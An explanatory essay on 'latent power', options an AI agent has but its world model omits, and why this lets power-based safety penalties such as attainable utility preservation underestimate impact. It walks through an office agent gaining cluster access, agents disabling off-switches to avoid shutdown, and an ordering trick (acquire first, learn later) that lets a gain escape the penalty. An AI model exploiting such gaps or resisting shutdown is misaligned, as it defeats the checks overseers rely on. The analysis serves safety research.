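# Latent power: options an AI agent has but its world model does not represent

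## How power penalties work and how an option goes missing

An AI agent's latent power is its ability to bring about outcomes by means that its world model does not represent. It matters to a family of safety proposals that subtract a penalty from the agent's reward whenever an action changes how much the agent could achieve. With such a penalty, the designer does not have to list everything the agent must not break or take over. The designer specifies a task and hopes the penalty will discourage damage that nobody thought to mention.

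The usual proposals compute an agent's power from what the agent has learned about its surroundings. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of these methods, point out that no agent will ever have access to the true dynamics of the world. The agent must therefore use an imperfect model to estimate both the default outcome and the departure from it. Naiff and Goel found the literature on this problem lacking, and thought the problem as important as the better-studied questions of what to measure and what to compare it with.

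*Modelled power* is the agent's power calculated from its own world model. *True power* is the same quantity calculated from the agent's real options in the real environment. *Latent power* is the power that comes from options the model does not represent. If the model is right about everything it does contain, latent power equals true power minus modelled power.

### Decision processes, Q-values and world models

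The standard setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP, a mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step. A *state* $s$ describes the situation at one moment, and an *action* $a$ is something the agent can do there. The *transition function* $T$ gives the probability of each possible next state after the agent acts. The *reward function* $R$ scores each step. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later reward counts. A reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

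A rule for choosing an action in every state is a *policy*. To compare actions, the agent uses Q-values. Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, explains the Q-value of an action in a state as how well you can achieve your goal if you take that action there. In symbols, for a reward function $R$,

$$Q_R(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q_R(s',a').$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The rest is the discounted value of the best the agent can do afterwards, averaged over the states it might reach next.

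An omission can cause an error at two points in that formula. The agent may have the wrong transition probabilities, so that a state where something valuable becomes possible gets no weight. Or the maximum may be taken over too few actions, so that the agent reaches the right state but overlooks the valuable action there.

A planning agent holds an estimate of $T$ as an explicit *world model*, which a person can inspect, at least in principle. Other agents store only Q-values, in a table or a neural network, and adjust them after each step using the reward and state that followed. Those values reflect assumptions about what leads to what, so these agents have an implicit world model. An option can be missing from either kind of model, but an implicit one has no separate list of transitions to check, so the only sign may be a Q-value that is too low.

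### Attainable utility, POWER and empowerment

Researchers have given "power" several formal meanings. The simplest starts from an *auxiliary reward*, a reward function $R_i$ that the agent is not trying to earn and that serves only as a measuring stick. The *attainable utility* for $R_i$ is the optimal value

$$V^*_{R_i}(s) = \max_a Q_{R_i}(s,a).$$

It is the score the agent would get on goal $i$ if it dropped everything else and pursued that goal from here.

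One goal is a narrow gauge. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, average over many. They draw reward functions from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and define

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

POWER is how well the agent could do, on average, at a goal picked at random. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the current state, which the agent did not control, and the factor in front keeps the quantity from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If each state's reward is an independent, uniformly random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has POWER 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle permanently in either of two states has POWER 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With $n$ such options, POWER is $n/(n+1)$.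 These values depend on the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. If $\mathcal{D}$ puts all the reward on the dead end, the dead end has the most POWER.

*Empowerment* comes from information theory and needs no goals. It treats the agent's actions as a message sent into the world and its later sensor readings as the message received:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I\big(A^n;\,S_{t+n} \mid s\big).$$

Here $A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions, $S_{t+n}$ is what the agent senses afterwards, and $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits one quantity reveals about the other. The maximum over all ways of choosing actions is the *channel capacity*, which *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) describes as the most information a channel can carry reliably. Empowerment thus measures how much the agent could influence what it later perceives. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013)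 show in *Empowerment* that, in a world without chance, it reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. On an open grid, an agent that can step in four directions or stay put has 25 two-step sequences, but they end on only 13 different squares, so its two-step empowerment is $\log_2 13$, about 3.7 bits.

The measures can disagree. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment requires choosing an arbitrary number of steps, and they give a small environment where its value alternates between odd and even numbers of steps and so never converges. For latent power, the similarity between the measures matters more than the difference, because each takes a maximum over what the agent could do and needs a prediction of what would follow.

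Early in the empowerment literature, Salge and colleagues distinguished an agent's actual empowerment, which depends on its body and its world, from the agent's approximation of it, which the quality of its world model can skew. The empowerment formula depends on the world model through the probabilities linking actions to later states, which *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) labels an "*n*-step world model".

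An appendix to Turner and colleagues contains the closest thing to a worked example comparing modelled and true POWER. In it, a start state leads to two rooms. The left room leads to either of two final states, with half of the available actions leading to each. The right room has $10^{10^{10}}$ actions, of which one leads to a third final state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. An agent that learns by trying actions at random soon knows how to reach the two final states on the left and the common one on the right, but it will almost certainly not find the other two in any reasonable time. The best policy it knows about therefore picks the best of three final states, while the optimal policy picks the best of five. With uniformly distributed rewards, the average reward is 3/4 for the first policy and 5/6 for the second.

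From the start state the gap looks small. Inside the rooms it reverses the ranking. By what the agent knows, the left room has power 2/3 and the right room 1/2. In truth the left room still has 2/3, and the right room has 3/4. It follows that a penalty on modelled power would treat the right-hand door as the cautious choice. (Whether a one-in-$10^{10^{10}}$ action deserves to count as power at all is a fair objection, and a separate question.)

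### The AUP reward, term by term

The best-known penalty of this type is *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced. The agent no longer maximizes the task reward $R$ alone. It maximizes

$$R_{\mathrm{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}.$$

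The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. The numerator is the sum, over the auxiliary rewards, of the absolute difference between what the agent could attain after action $a$ and what it could attain after doing nothing for one step.

The denominator is the *scaling term*. Reward functions have no natural unit, so doubling every auxiliary reward would double the numerator without changing what the agent can do. Dividing by the total value of waiting turns the penalty into a proportion. Other divisors are possible, and the choice matters once the agent's abilities grow. The *penalty strength* $\lambda$ sets how heavily this proportion counts against the task reward. Turner and colleagues interpret it loosely as the designer's belief about how badly $R$ might be misspecified. Their small grid environments gave a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, and the default $\lambda$ was 0.67.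 When $\lambda$ was above 1, the agent never finished, because reaching the goal ended the episode and any chance of further auxiliary reward, which made the scaled penalty exactly 1 and the net reward, $1-\lambda$, negative.

AUP compares each action with one step of inaction because two alternative baselines can encourage unwanted behavior. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of each. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop the world from changing by itself, so it would lift a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it. If the baseline is the state that would have resulted had the agent never acted, called the *inaction baseline*, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a belt collects the reward, then puts the vase back so that it breaks,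 because it would have broken without the agent. AUP's *stepwise inaction baseline* is what would happen if the agent skipped only its current action, so AUP penalizes each change once, when the agent makes it.

That baseline presumes that doing nothing is harmless, which Naiff and Goel note is false for a self-driving car partway through a bend. It also undercounts delayed effects. Suppose an agent will be shut off permanently in two steps unless it disables its off-switch. Comparing one step of disabling with one step of waiting shows little difference, because after waiting the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. Turner and colleagues put the resulting penalty at 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at their discount factor of 0.996. They fix this by simulating both branches for several more steps, with no further action from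 the agent, before comparing them. That simulation needs an explicit world model, so the fix makes the penalty depend more on the model's completeness.

The absolute value also needs defending. It penalizes gains as well as losses, to discourage the agent from avoiding correction. A side-effect penalty might reasonably count only losses, as the relative reachability measure of Krakovna and colleagues does, since nobody minds if the agent becomes better at the goal its designers really wanted. But if doing nothing leads to shutdown, the auxiliary values after inaction are low, and an agent that hides in the factory raises them. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Turner and colleagues found small-scale experimental support for penalizing gains when they ran seven agents through five grid environments. The full AUP planner behaved as intended in all five, while the variant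 that penalized only decreases disabled its off-switch, as did relative reachability.

AUP also needs little information about what to protect. In those experiments, five random auxiliary rewards were enough. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) scaled the method to large worlds based on Conway's Game of Life with a single randomly generated auxiliary reward. Turner explained this informally on AXRP by saying that abilities tend to rise and fall together. Death removes all of them, for example, and extra speed helps with most. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner cautions that he offers a way to reduce an agent's impact, not one that reliably prevents power-seeking.

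None of this tests what happens when the agent's model lacks an option. The planners in the 2019 experiments had perfect models of how their grids behaved. The agent learned its auxiliary Q-values, but over 6,000 episodes in tiny worlds with five actions, and it explored at random for the first 4,000. The proof that the AUP values converge assumes finitely many states and actions, and endless exploration. Neither condition is guaranteed for a system working in an office. Adding more auxiliary rewards would not help, because each $Q_{R_i}$ draws on the same estimate of what the agent can do, so an option missing from that estimate is missing from every term of the sum.

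### Where an option drops out

An option can be absent from the calculation for quite different reasons:

- The agent has never conceived of the action, so the maximum in the Q-value does not range over it.
- The agent has taken the action but never observed its effect, perhaps because the effect occurs on a machine it cannot see.
- The class of models it learns from is too narrow, so that no candidate contains the option and more data will not bring it in.
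- The horizon is too short, and the calculation stops before the option pays off.
- The tool that would make the option usable is not yet attached, so a figure computed today has no entry for it.

Empowerment, by definition, excludes effects that the agent cannot observe. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) counts an agent's influence only to the extent that the agent can observe it. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) builds this restriction into the formula as a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future state count. The restriction is reasonable for a measure meant to guide the agent's own behaviour, but a safety penalty with the same restriction would exempt any effects the agent cannot observe.

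An option missing from an agent's world model is different from one the agent is unsure about. An agent that thinks an account has a 10 per cent chance of unlocking a cluster of computers can include that possibility in the expected value, weighted by its probability, so it will have some effect on the penalty. An agent with no representation of the cluster is *unaware* of it, and the penalty is the same as if the cluster did not exist.

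### An office agent and a computer account

Suppose an office agent can open a computer account, which earns a task reward of 0.5. There is one auxiliary reward, and $\lambda = 1$. If the agent waits, its auxiliary value is 10. Its model represents the account only as a place to keep files, so under the model, opening one raises the auxiliary value to 11. But the account can also run jobs on a cluster, which makes the actual value 30.

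The offer lapses if the agent waits. If it did not, the agent could open the account one step later, and waiting would have almost as high a true value as opening it now. Waiting earns no task reward and no penalty, so the agent should act only if the net figure is above zero.

| | As modelled | In truth |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary value if it opens the account | 11 | 30 |
| Auxiliary value if it waits | 10 | 10 |
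| Penalty | (11 − 10) / 10 = 0.1 | (30 − 10) / 10 = 2.0 |
| Task reward minus penalty | 0.5 − 0.1 = +0.4 | 0.5 − 2.0 = −1.5 |
| Better choice | Open the account | Wait |

The agent opens the account. It applied the penalty correctly to the figures it had, and both columns use the same formula, baseline and $\lambda$. The true gain is 20. The model accounts for 1 of that, and the other 19 is latent power.

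The agent's decision changes at an auxiliary value of 15, where the penalty equals the task reward. The model could therefore have greatly underestimated the cluster and still led to the right choice, since representing a quarter of the gain would have brought the agent to that threshold. Increasing the penalty is a poor substitute for a more accurate model. With the modelled values, $\lambda$ would have to exceed 5 before the agent declined, and at that strength it would also refuse any other job worth 0.5 that changed its auxiliary value by more than a tenth. A penalty that counted only losses would not help even with a perfect model, because it would be zero in both columns and the agent would open the account for the full 0.5.

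## Decide whether an unrecognized option counts as power

Maisy is standing in front of a safe. She doesn't know the combination, which is 448-961-5237. Nothing prevents her from dialling those digits, and the safe would open if she did, yet most people would say that she can't open it. Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, thinks there is also a sense in which she can, and that "can" is ambiguous between the two senses.

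The office agent is in a similar position once it has opened its account. The account lets it run jobs on a cluster, but the agent doesn't know this. Opening the account raised its auxiliary value from 10 to 30 in one sense of "can", and from 10 to 11 in the other. Anyone who sets a penalty on power has to choose one of these figures or a value between them.

### Effective and transparent ability

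Schwarz's name for the weaker sense is *effective* ability. An agent can do something effectively if it could make some decision that would cause it to do that thing. Deciding to dial 448-961-5237 would cause Maisy to open the safe, so she can open it effectively. The decision has to be one that the agent could really make. (If someone has severe arachnophobia, deciding to pick up a spider may not qualify.)

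*Transparent* ability also requires knowledge. Some available decision would cause the agent to do the thing, and the agent knows that it would, provided that the thing is under the agent's control. Maisy could decide to dial any of ten billion combinations, but she doesn't know which one would open the safe.

The proviso covers agents that underestimate what they can do. Schwarz imagines Dotty, alone in a room with a single unlocked door that she wrongly believes is locked. Dotty can obviously open the door. She doesn't know that deciding to open it would work, but she knows it would work if opening the door is in her power. If the room instead has three doors, only one of them unlocked, and trying a wrong door sets off an alarm and locks the right one, Dotty doesn't know which door to open and can leave only by luck.

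In the one-door case, Dotty's model of the room has no way out, so a power penalty calculated from that model would give her the power of a prisoner. An office agent is in the same situation if it wrongly believes its account lacks permission to run jobs but would succeed the first time it tried. Modelled power can therefore leave out even transparent ability, the more demanding kind. The view that only transparent ability should count does not by itself justify using the agent's own figures.

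Schwarz later loosens the definition so that the agent need not pick out the right decision in advance, as long as making it gives the agent good reason to believe that it will succeed. The same proviso applies as before, and the reason has to come from the decision itself. Suppose that as soon as Maisy forms the intention to dial the right digits, a brain scanner tells her that she is about to open the safe. She would then open it knowingly, but she still can't open it in the strong sense, because she would be relying on the scanner.

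Maisy lacks information, and how much that matters depends on how fast she can search. If she may try as often as she likes, she knows that dialing every combination will work. At ten seconds a try, she would need more than three thousand years to try them all. A program making a million attempts per second would need less than three hours, so a gap in knowledge that amounts to an inability for a person can be only a short delay for a machine.

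Schwarz wants the stronger sense because it fits obligation and advice. If opening the safe would prevent a tragedy, nobody would blame Maisy for leaving it shut, and telling her to open it would be useless without also giving her the digits. But a safety penalty isn't meant to assign blame, and an agent can use an effective ability by accident or after someone tells it the missing fact. *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* sets aside a body's power to displace water when it falls into a pond by accident, because the person isn't then acting as an agent. That is reasonable for a theory of agency, but the fall still affects people beside the pond.

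Other philosophers consider whether ability requires control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes Alfred Mele's distinction between simple ability and intentional ability. A person who rolls a six with a fair die has the simple ability to do so, but intentional ability requires some control over the result. Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, argues that ability doesn't require control in any substantial sense. His example is Susie, a clumsy dart player who hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. It is natural to say there is a 0.1 per cent chance that she will be able to hit it at three o'clock. If ability required control, that chance should be zero, because Susie certainly doesn't have control.

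Mandelkern is writing about the meaning of "able", and his evidence is his own intuition and some informal polling. Still, the answer about Susie suggests that we could weight an option by the chance that the agent would succeed at it, instead of counting it fully or not at all. The two rare final states in the earlier room with $10^{10^{10}}$ actions would then add almost nothing to the agent's power.

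### Knowing that a plan exists and knowing the plan

*Strategically Knowing How* (Fervari, Herzig and colleagues, 2017) formalizes the knowledge that Maisy lacks. Its example is a doctor who must cure a patient's pain without knowing whether the patient has an allergy. If there is no allergy, pills will cure the pain and surgery isn't an option. If there is an allergy, surgery will certainly work and pills might. Because the doctor can test for the allergy, the doctor knows how to cure the pain by testing first, then operating if the result is positive and giving pills if it is negative.

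Take away the test. The doctor still knows that some treatment would work, because there is one for each case. But there is no treatment of which the doctor knows that it would work. Let $\varphi(x)$ mean "$x$ is a way to reach the goal" and let $K$ mean "the agent knows that". The doctor without a test has

$$K\,\exists x\,\varphi(x) \quad\text{but not}\quad \exists x\,K\varphi(x).$$

Maisy's case has the same form. She knows that some combination opens the safe, and there is no combination that she knows opens it.

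Fervari and colleagues define knowing how by the second formula. An agent knows how to reach a goal if there is a strategy that it knows will reach the goal after finitely many steps. The strategy must be *uniform*, meaning it prescribes the same action in any two situations the agent can't tell apart. Without that condition, "operate if there is an allergy, otherwise give pills" would count as a strategy for the doctor who has no test.

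One theorem of this logic is that if an agent knows how to get into a position where it knows how to do something, it already knows how to do it. For example, the doctor with the test can't yet name the right treatment, but she knows how to find out, and can combine testing and treating into one strategy. By the same reasoning, an agent that knows that a help page explains how to run jobs, and knows how to open the page, already knows how to run jobs, so a penalty applied only after it reads the page would come too late.

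Another theorem of this logic is that an agent that doesn't know how to do something knows that it doesn't know how. An agent without the know-how can't know that it has it, and in standard logics of knowledge an agent always knows what it doesn't know. Since an agent that knows how to do something also knows that it knows how, the agent can conclude that it lacks the know-how. This is right for Maisy, who could tell anyone who asked that she doesn't have the combination, but wrong for the office agent, which has never thought about running jobs. The agents in this logic may be uncertain which situation they are in, but the list of possible situations and actions is fixed, and the logic has no way to represent an action that an agent has never conceived of. In practice, asking an agent what it doesn't know how to do could uncover cases like Maisy's but would miss cases of unawareness.

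Conversely, people can know how to do something they are unable to do. Boylan (2024) notes in *Knowing How Is Knowing How You Are (Or Could Have Been) Able* that there are many well-known cases of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a retired ski instructor who can no longer get down the slopes but could still teach. Similarly, if an agent's world model contains a plan it can't carry out because someone has revoked its access, its modelled power is greater than its true power. This error is more tolerable than underestimating power, because it makes the penalty too large for actions that seem to gain power.

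### The soldiers, and plans nobody would find

Turner described the same difficulty with his own definition of power in a five-minute talk in June 2020, which appeared on the forum LessWrong under his username, TurnTrout. He imagined a dozen soldiers about to shoot you and said you would probably still have a lot of power, measured as your average optimal value over many goals. He reasoned that human brains aren't secure systems, so there is probably some bizarre series of twitches that would incapacitate the soldiers just by being seen. The optimal policy for almost any goal would begin with those twitches and then pursue the goal.

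One commenter found this plausible but wasn't sure it was "probable", and another cited epilepsy as evidence that something like it is possible. The argument doesn't depend on the details. Any complicated environment may allow a sequence of actions that would achieve extraordinary results but that nobody will ever find, and an optimal value takes that sequence into account.

This is a serious problem for a penalty based on true power, because such a sequence can hide smaller gains. Suppose an extremely unlikely string of keystrokes would exploit a flaw in the office software and give the agent an auxiliary value of 1,000, whether it opens the account or waits. The true value is then the same in both cases, so the penalty is zero regardless of the cluster. The "true" value of 30 in the office example already leaves out sequences this unlikely.

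Turner's preferred solution was to replace the perfect optimizer with a particular learning algorithm, say one of about human ability. The algorithm takes a history of observations and a goal, and produces a policy. Power is then how well these policies would do on average over goals. In the notation used earlier, with $A$ for the algorithm and $h$ for the history, this replaces the optimal value $V^*_R$ with $V_R^{A(h,R)}$, the value of the policy that $A$ would produce. When you face the soldiers, that value is low because a human-level algorithm wouldn't come up with the twitches.

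This measure differs from modelled power too. Modelled power depends on what the agent currently believes it could achieve, whereas Turner's measure depends on what would happen if the algorithm really tried. Suppose that the office agent, given an auxiliary goal and a day to work on it, would find the cluster in 40 per cent of attempts. Counting 30 for those attempts and 11 for the rest, its auxiliary value with the account is

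$$0.4 \times 30 + 0.6 \times 11 = 18.6.$$

The penalty for opening the account is then $(18.6-10)/10 = 0.86$. That is more than the task reward of 0.5, so the agent should decline. The decision switches when the chance of finding the cluster is about 21 per cent. A designer using this measure would only need to judge whether the chance was above or below that figure.

Daniel Filan, who was in the audience, doubted that real systems have the required form. A network that has learned to play an Atari game isn't obviously a function of a goal, and there may be no place in it to insert a different one. Turner agreed that this would worry anyone who wanted to implement the measure, but said he saw it mainly as a conceptual tool. The worry is smaller for an agent built on a language model, because a tester can change its goal by changing its written instructions. The tester then has to make sure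 the model is really trying to achieve the new goal.

Ben Pace raised a more basic objection. Much seemed to him to depend on the notion of an attainable policy, and he didn't know how to define which solutions a human could find. He had the same trouble with AI systems, which might at some point cross a threshold and start taking more control of the world. Turner suggested limiting how much history the algorithm receives or how long it searches, but said he didn't have clean answers yet.

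I think Pace is right that there is no single cutoff for when an unrecognized option counts as power, as the safe's search times show.

A designer can still fix a search budget, such as the time and computing the agent will have in deployment, and ask what the agent could find within it. The budget has to cover options that the agent would normally skip. *The Priority of the Epistemic* describes how people typically don't consider a course of action at all if it seems to require too much knowledge they lack. A planner that prunes its options in the same way will report less power than it would have if it acquired the missing knowledge.

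### Whether an agent can expect to gain power by learning

Rob Miles asked Turner how power could ever change over time. Someone who gets out of a box seems to gain power, but if they could already think of a good escape plan, they may have had that power while still inside. The theorem about knowing how to come to know how also supports the view that they already had it.

An agent with consistent beliefs about the future doesn't expect its power to rise, because its current estimate already includes whatever it expects to gain. It sees itself gaining power only when something surprises it, as when it thinks its box is too hard to escape and then someone lets it out. Turner called this the big issue with thinking about power in terms of optimal value.

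Suppose the office agent has opened the account and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it can use the account to run jobs. Its auxiliary value is $0.1 \times 30 + 0.9 \times 11 = 12.9$. Checking will either raise the value to 30 or lower it to 11, but the average of those, weighted by their probabilities, is still 12.9, so the expected change is zero.

Turner's point is different from the standard result that free information never lowers expected value, but the two are compatible. The standard result compares an agent that can look before choosing with one that can't, while Turner compared one agent's estimates at two different times. Suppose the agent may open only one of two accounts and knows that exactly one comes with the cluster. If it chooses blindly, it can expect $(30+11)/2 = 20.5$. If it can look first, it gets 30. Looking can't make it worse off, since it could ignore what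 it saw. An agent that knows it will be able to look already values its position at 30, so its estimate stays the same after it looks.

Neither claim helps an unaware agent. Before it reads the help page, the office agent puts its auxiliary value at 11 and expects it to be 11 afterwards. When it reads about the cluster, the value becomes 30. The 11 did not include any probability that a cluster existed, and the agent had no reason to think the page was worth reading.

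### How the gain can escape AUP

Suppose that in the office example the agent opens the account on Monday, reads the help page and learns about the cluster on Wednesday, and runs its first job on Friday. I derived the penalty that AUP, with its stepwise inaction baseline, would give on each day from the formula, not from an experiment.

Monday's penalty is 0.1, as before, and none of it is for the cluster. On Wednesday, before the agent reads the page, its model gives an auxiliary value of 11 whether it reads or waits. The penalty for reading is zero. Reading then changes the model, and from that moment the account is worth 30. But the agent has the account whether it acts or waits, so for an ordinary action such as filing a report the penalty is

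$$\frac{|30-30|}{30} = 0.$$

AUP does not penalize Friday's job either, unless running it changes what the agent could achieve later. AUP compares two branches under one model at one time, so it does not measure the gain of 19, which appears only when the new model's figures are compared with the old model's.

The derivation rests on several assumptions:

- On Monday the agent is unaware of the cluster. If it had given the cluster a 10 per cent chance, Monday's penalty would have been 0.29.
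- The account survives a step of waiting. If it were about to lapse on Thursday, renewing it would lead to 30 and waiting to 10, and the agent would face the full penalty of 2.0.
- Nobody goes back and recalculates Monday's penalty with Wednesday's model.
- The action under consideration doesn't itself add to or reduce what the agent can do with the account.

The gain would also show up if the baseline were a world in which the agent had never acted, because the values after Wednesday would be 30 and 10. The agent would then have a reason to close the account. The same tendency to undo its own effects made the agent in the earlier example put a vase back to be broken, but here the designer would want it.

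The penalty also depends on the order of events. If the agent had read the help page before opening the account, it would have faced the full penalty of 2.0 on Monday and declined. An agent that opens the account first and reads the page later ends up with the same account and the same knowledge, but a penalty of 0.1.

### Four times to charge for the cluster

To close this gap, a designer has to specify when to penalize the agent. The table uses Monday's divisor of 10 throughout so that the penalties are comparable.

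| Rule | Monday: opens account | Wednesday: learns of cluster | Friday: runs first job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP as it stands | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Charge on acquisition | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Charge on learning | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Charge at both | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0 | 3.9 |
| Charge on use | 0.1 | 0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The great advantage of charging on acquisition is that the agent can still refuse. Of the single charges, only this one discourages the agent from opening the account on Monday. It also covers accidents and the possibility that a colleague or an attacker mentions the cluster to the agent on Tuesday. But the agent can't calculate this charge because it doesn't know about the cluster. Someone who knows the environment better has to calculate it, and has to leave out the miraculous keystrokes.

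Penalizing the agent when it learns of an option requires no outside knowledge, because the designer can compare the agent's auxiliary value just before and just after its model changes and penalize the difference. This is also the earliest point at which the agent can do anything about the cluster. If the rule waives the penalty for an agent that closes the account, Wednesday's penalty of 1.9 is a reason for it to give up the option. Without a waiver, the penalty comes too late to affect anything except the agent's willingness to learn, since an agent that foresees such penalties has a reason to avoid finding things out.

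Penalizing an agent only when it uses an option avoids penalizing it for knowing about the option. This rule is also the easiest to check, since jobs on a cluster, for example, leave logs. It suits options that are common and mostly harmless. Everyone in an office can set off the fire alarm, and it would be odd to penalize them just for being able to. The rule doesn't suit options that do their damage the first time they are used. Once an agent has disabled its off-switch, for example, it may be too late for anyone to penalize it.

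Applying the full penalty both when the agent acquires an option and when it learns of it is double counting. Applying a penalty at both times is easier to justify if the Monday penalty is an estimate and the Wednesday penalty corrects it. With a 40 per cent chance that the agent would find the cluster, the Monday penalty is 0.86, which is already enough to make the agent decline. If the designer lets it open the account anyway and it finds the cluster, the correction adds 1.14, for a total of 2.0. If the deployment ends and it hasn't found the cluster, the correction subtracts 0.76, leaving a total of 0.1. The average correction is zero, since $0.4 \times 1.14 = 0.6 \times 0.76$.

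For an option like the cluster, this last version seems the best of the four. It puts most of the pressure on the decision the agent can still refuse, counts only what the agent could plausibly find, and doesn't require the designer to be right on Monday. But it needs an estimate from outside the agent's model. The correction also averages to zero only if the agent can't influence whether it finds the cluster, because an agent with that influence would prefer the outcome that brings the refund.

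## Work out whether the measure errs low or high

The office agent's model gave opening the account an auxiliary value of 11, but the true value was 30. A model whose only flaw is that it leaves out options can underestimate the agent's power but not overestimate it. A penalty compares two such estimates, so it can be too high or too low. Most real models also contain other mistakes, so they can overestimate power too.

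### Missing options make power look too low

Let $\Pi$ be the set of all policies the agent could follow in the real environment, and $\Pi_M$ the set that its model can represent. Write $\hat V^\pi_R(s)$ for the value that the model predicts for a policy, and $V^\pi_R(s)$ for the true value. If the model is right about every policy it represents, then

$$\Pi_M \subseteq \Pi \quad\text{and}\quad \hat V^\pi_R(s) = V^\pi_R(s)\ \text{ for every } \pi \in \Pi_M,$$

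$$\text{so}\quad \max_{\pi\in\Pi_M} \hat V^\pi_R(s) \;=\; \max_{\pi\in\Pi_M} V^\pi_R(s) \;\le\; \max_{\pi\in\Pi} V^\pi_R(s).$$

The left-hand side is the optimal value in the model and the right-hand side is the true optimal value. They are equal when the missing options wouldn't help with $R$. For example, if $R$ is an auxiliary reward for tidy folders, access to a cluster wouldn't help. The same inequality holds for POWER because it averages these values over many reward functions.

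Empowerment errs low when the model omits options, because it is a maximum over ways of choosing action sequences. It can't exceed the logarithm of the number of sequences available, so a model that lists eight sequences can never give more than 3 bits. Some methods omit options deliberately to save computation. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes "impoverished empowerment", which keeps only the action sequences that contribute most.

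When a calculation takes a minimum over actions, leaving one out can make the measure err high rather than low. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an AI system that tries to increase people's power, as computed from the system's world model. To simulate how a person would value her options, the system assumes that she expects it to take the worst action still open to it. If the model omits one of the system's harmful actions, the worst case may look milder than it is, so the omission can only raise the computed value of her options.

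Heitzig and Potham also prove that empowerment is never higher than a version of their own metric computed from the same model, in a simple one-step setting with fully rational people. So an estimate is low or high only relative to the true value of the same measure.

### A penalty can err in either direction

Let $\ell(a)$ be the true auxiliary value after action $a$ minus the modelled value. If the model only omits options, $\ell$ is never negative. But AUP penalizes a change, and

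$$\text{true change} = \text{modelled change} + \ell(a) - \ell(\varnothing).$$

Latent power that the agent has in both branches cancels out. Suppose everyone in the office can already run jobs on the cluster through a shared login, and the cluster has plenty of storage. Opening an account then adds nothing, so the true value is 30 either way and the penalty should be zero. The agent's model contains neither the cluster nor the login, so it still gives 11 with the account and 10 without it, and AUP applies a penalty of 0.1. The penalty is too high even though the model underestimates the agent's power in both branches.

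The table compares this case with four others. The task reward is still 0.5, and the agent should open the account only if the penalty is less than 0.5.

| Situation | Modelled value: open / wait | Modelled penalty | True value: open / wait | True penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The account brings the cluster, and the agent doesn't know | 11 / 10 | 0.1 | 30 / 10 | 2.0 |
| The cluster is open to the agent anyway, and it doesn't know | 11 / 10 | 0.1 | 30 / 30 | 0 |
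| Opening the account ends access that the agent didn't know it had | 11 / 10 | 0.1 | 11 / 30 | 0.63 |
| The agent wrongly expects the account to bring the cluster | 30 / 10 | 2.0 | 11 / 10 | 0.1 |
| The agent wrongly thinks it can already use the cluster, which really comes with the account | 30 / 30 | 0 | 30 / 10 | 2.0 |

An agent that wrongly expects the account to bring the cluster turns down a harmless job, which is a tolerable result of overestimating. The overestimate in the last row is worse, because the agent's belief in an option it doesn't have raises the value of waiting and hides a real gain of 20. Overestimating an agent's power is cautious only if the overestimate applies to what the agent would have after acting.

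The divisor adds a separate error. Suppose the cluster is open to everyone and the account actually adds 1, so the true values are 31 and 30. The model's estimate of the change is correct, but dividing it by 10 instead of 30 makes the penalty three times too large.

### Estimates of empowerment

Even with a complete model, an estimate of empowerment can be too low. Empowerment depends on how well someone who saw the result of an action could work out which action caused it. An exact calculation needs the probability of each action given the result, which is usually intractable, so many methods train a neural network $q$ to guess the action. *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017) uses this approach. For any distribution $\omega$ over actions,

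$$I(A;S' \mid s) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(a \mid s', s) - \log \omega(a \mid s)\big].$$

The right-hand side is a *variational lower bound*. It equals the mutual information only if $q$ matches the true probabilities. Suppose four buttons each light a different lamp and the agent presses them equally often. The mutual information is then $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If the network distinguishes only left lamps from right lamps, it assigns probability 1/2 to each of two buttons, and the bound gives 1 bit. The method also searches for the best $\omega$, and an incomplete search lowers the estimate further.

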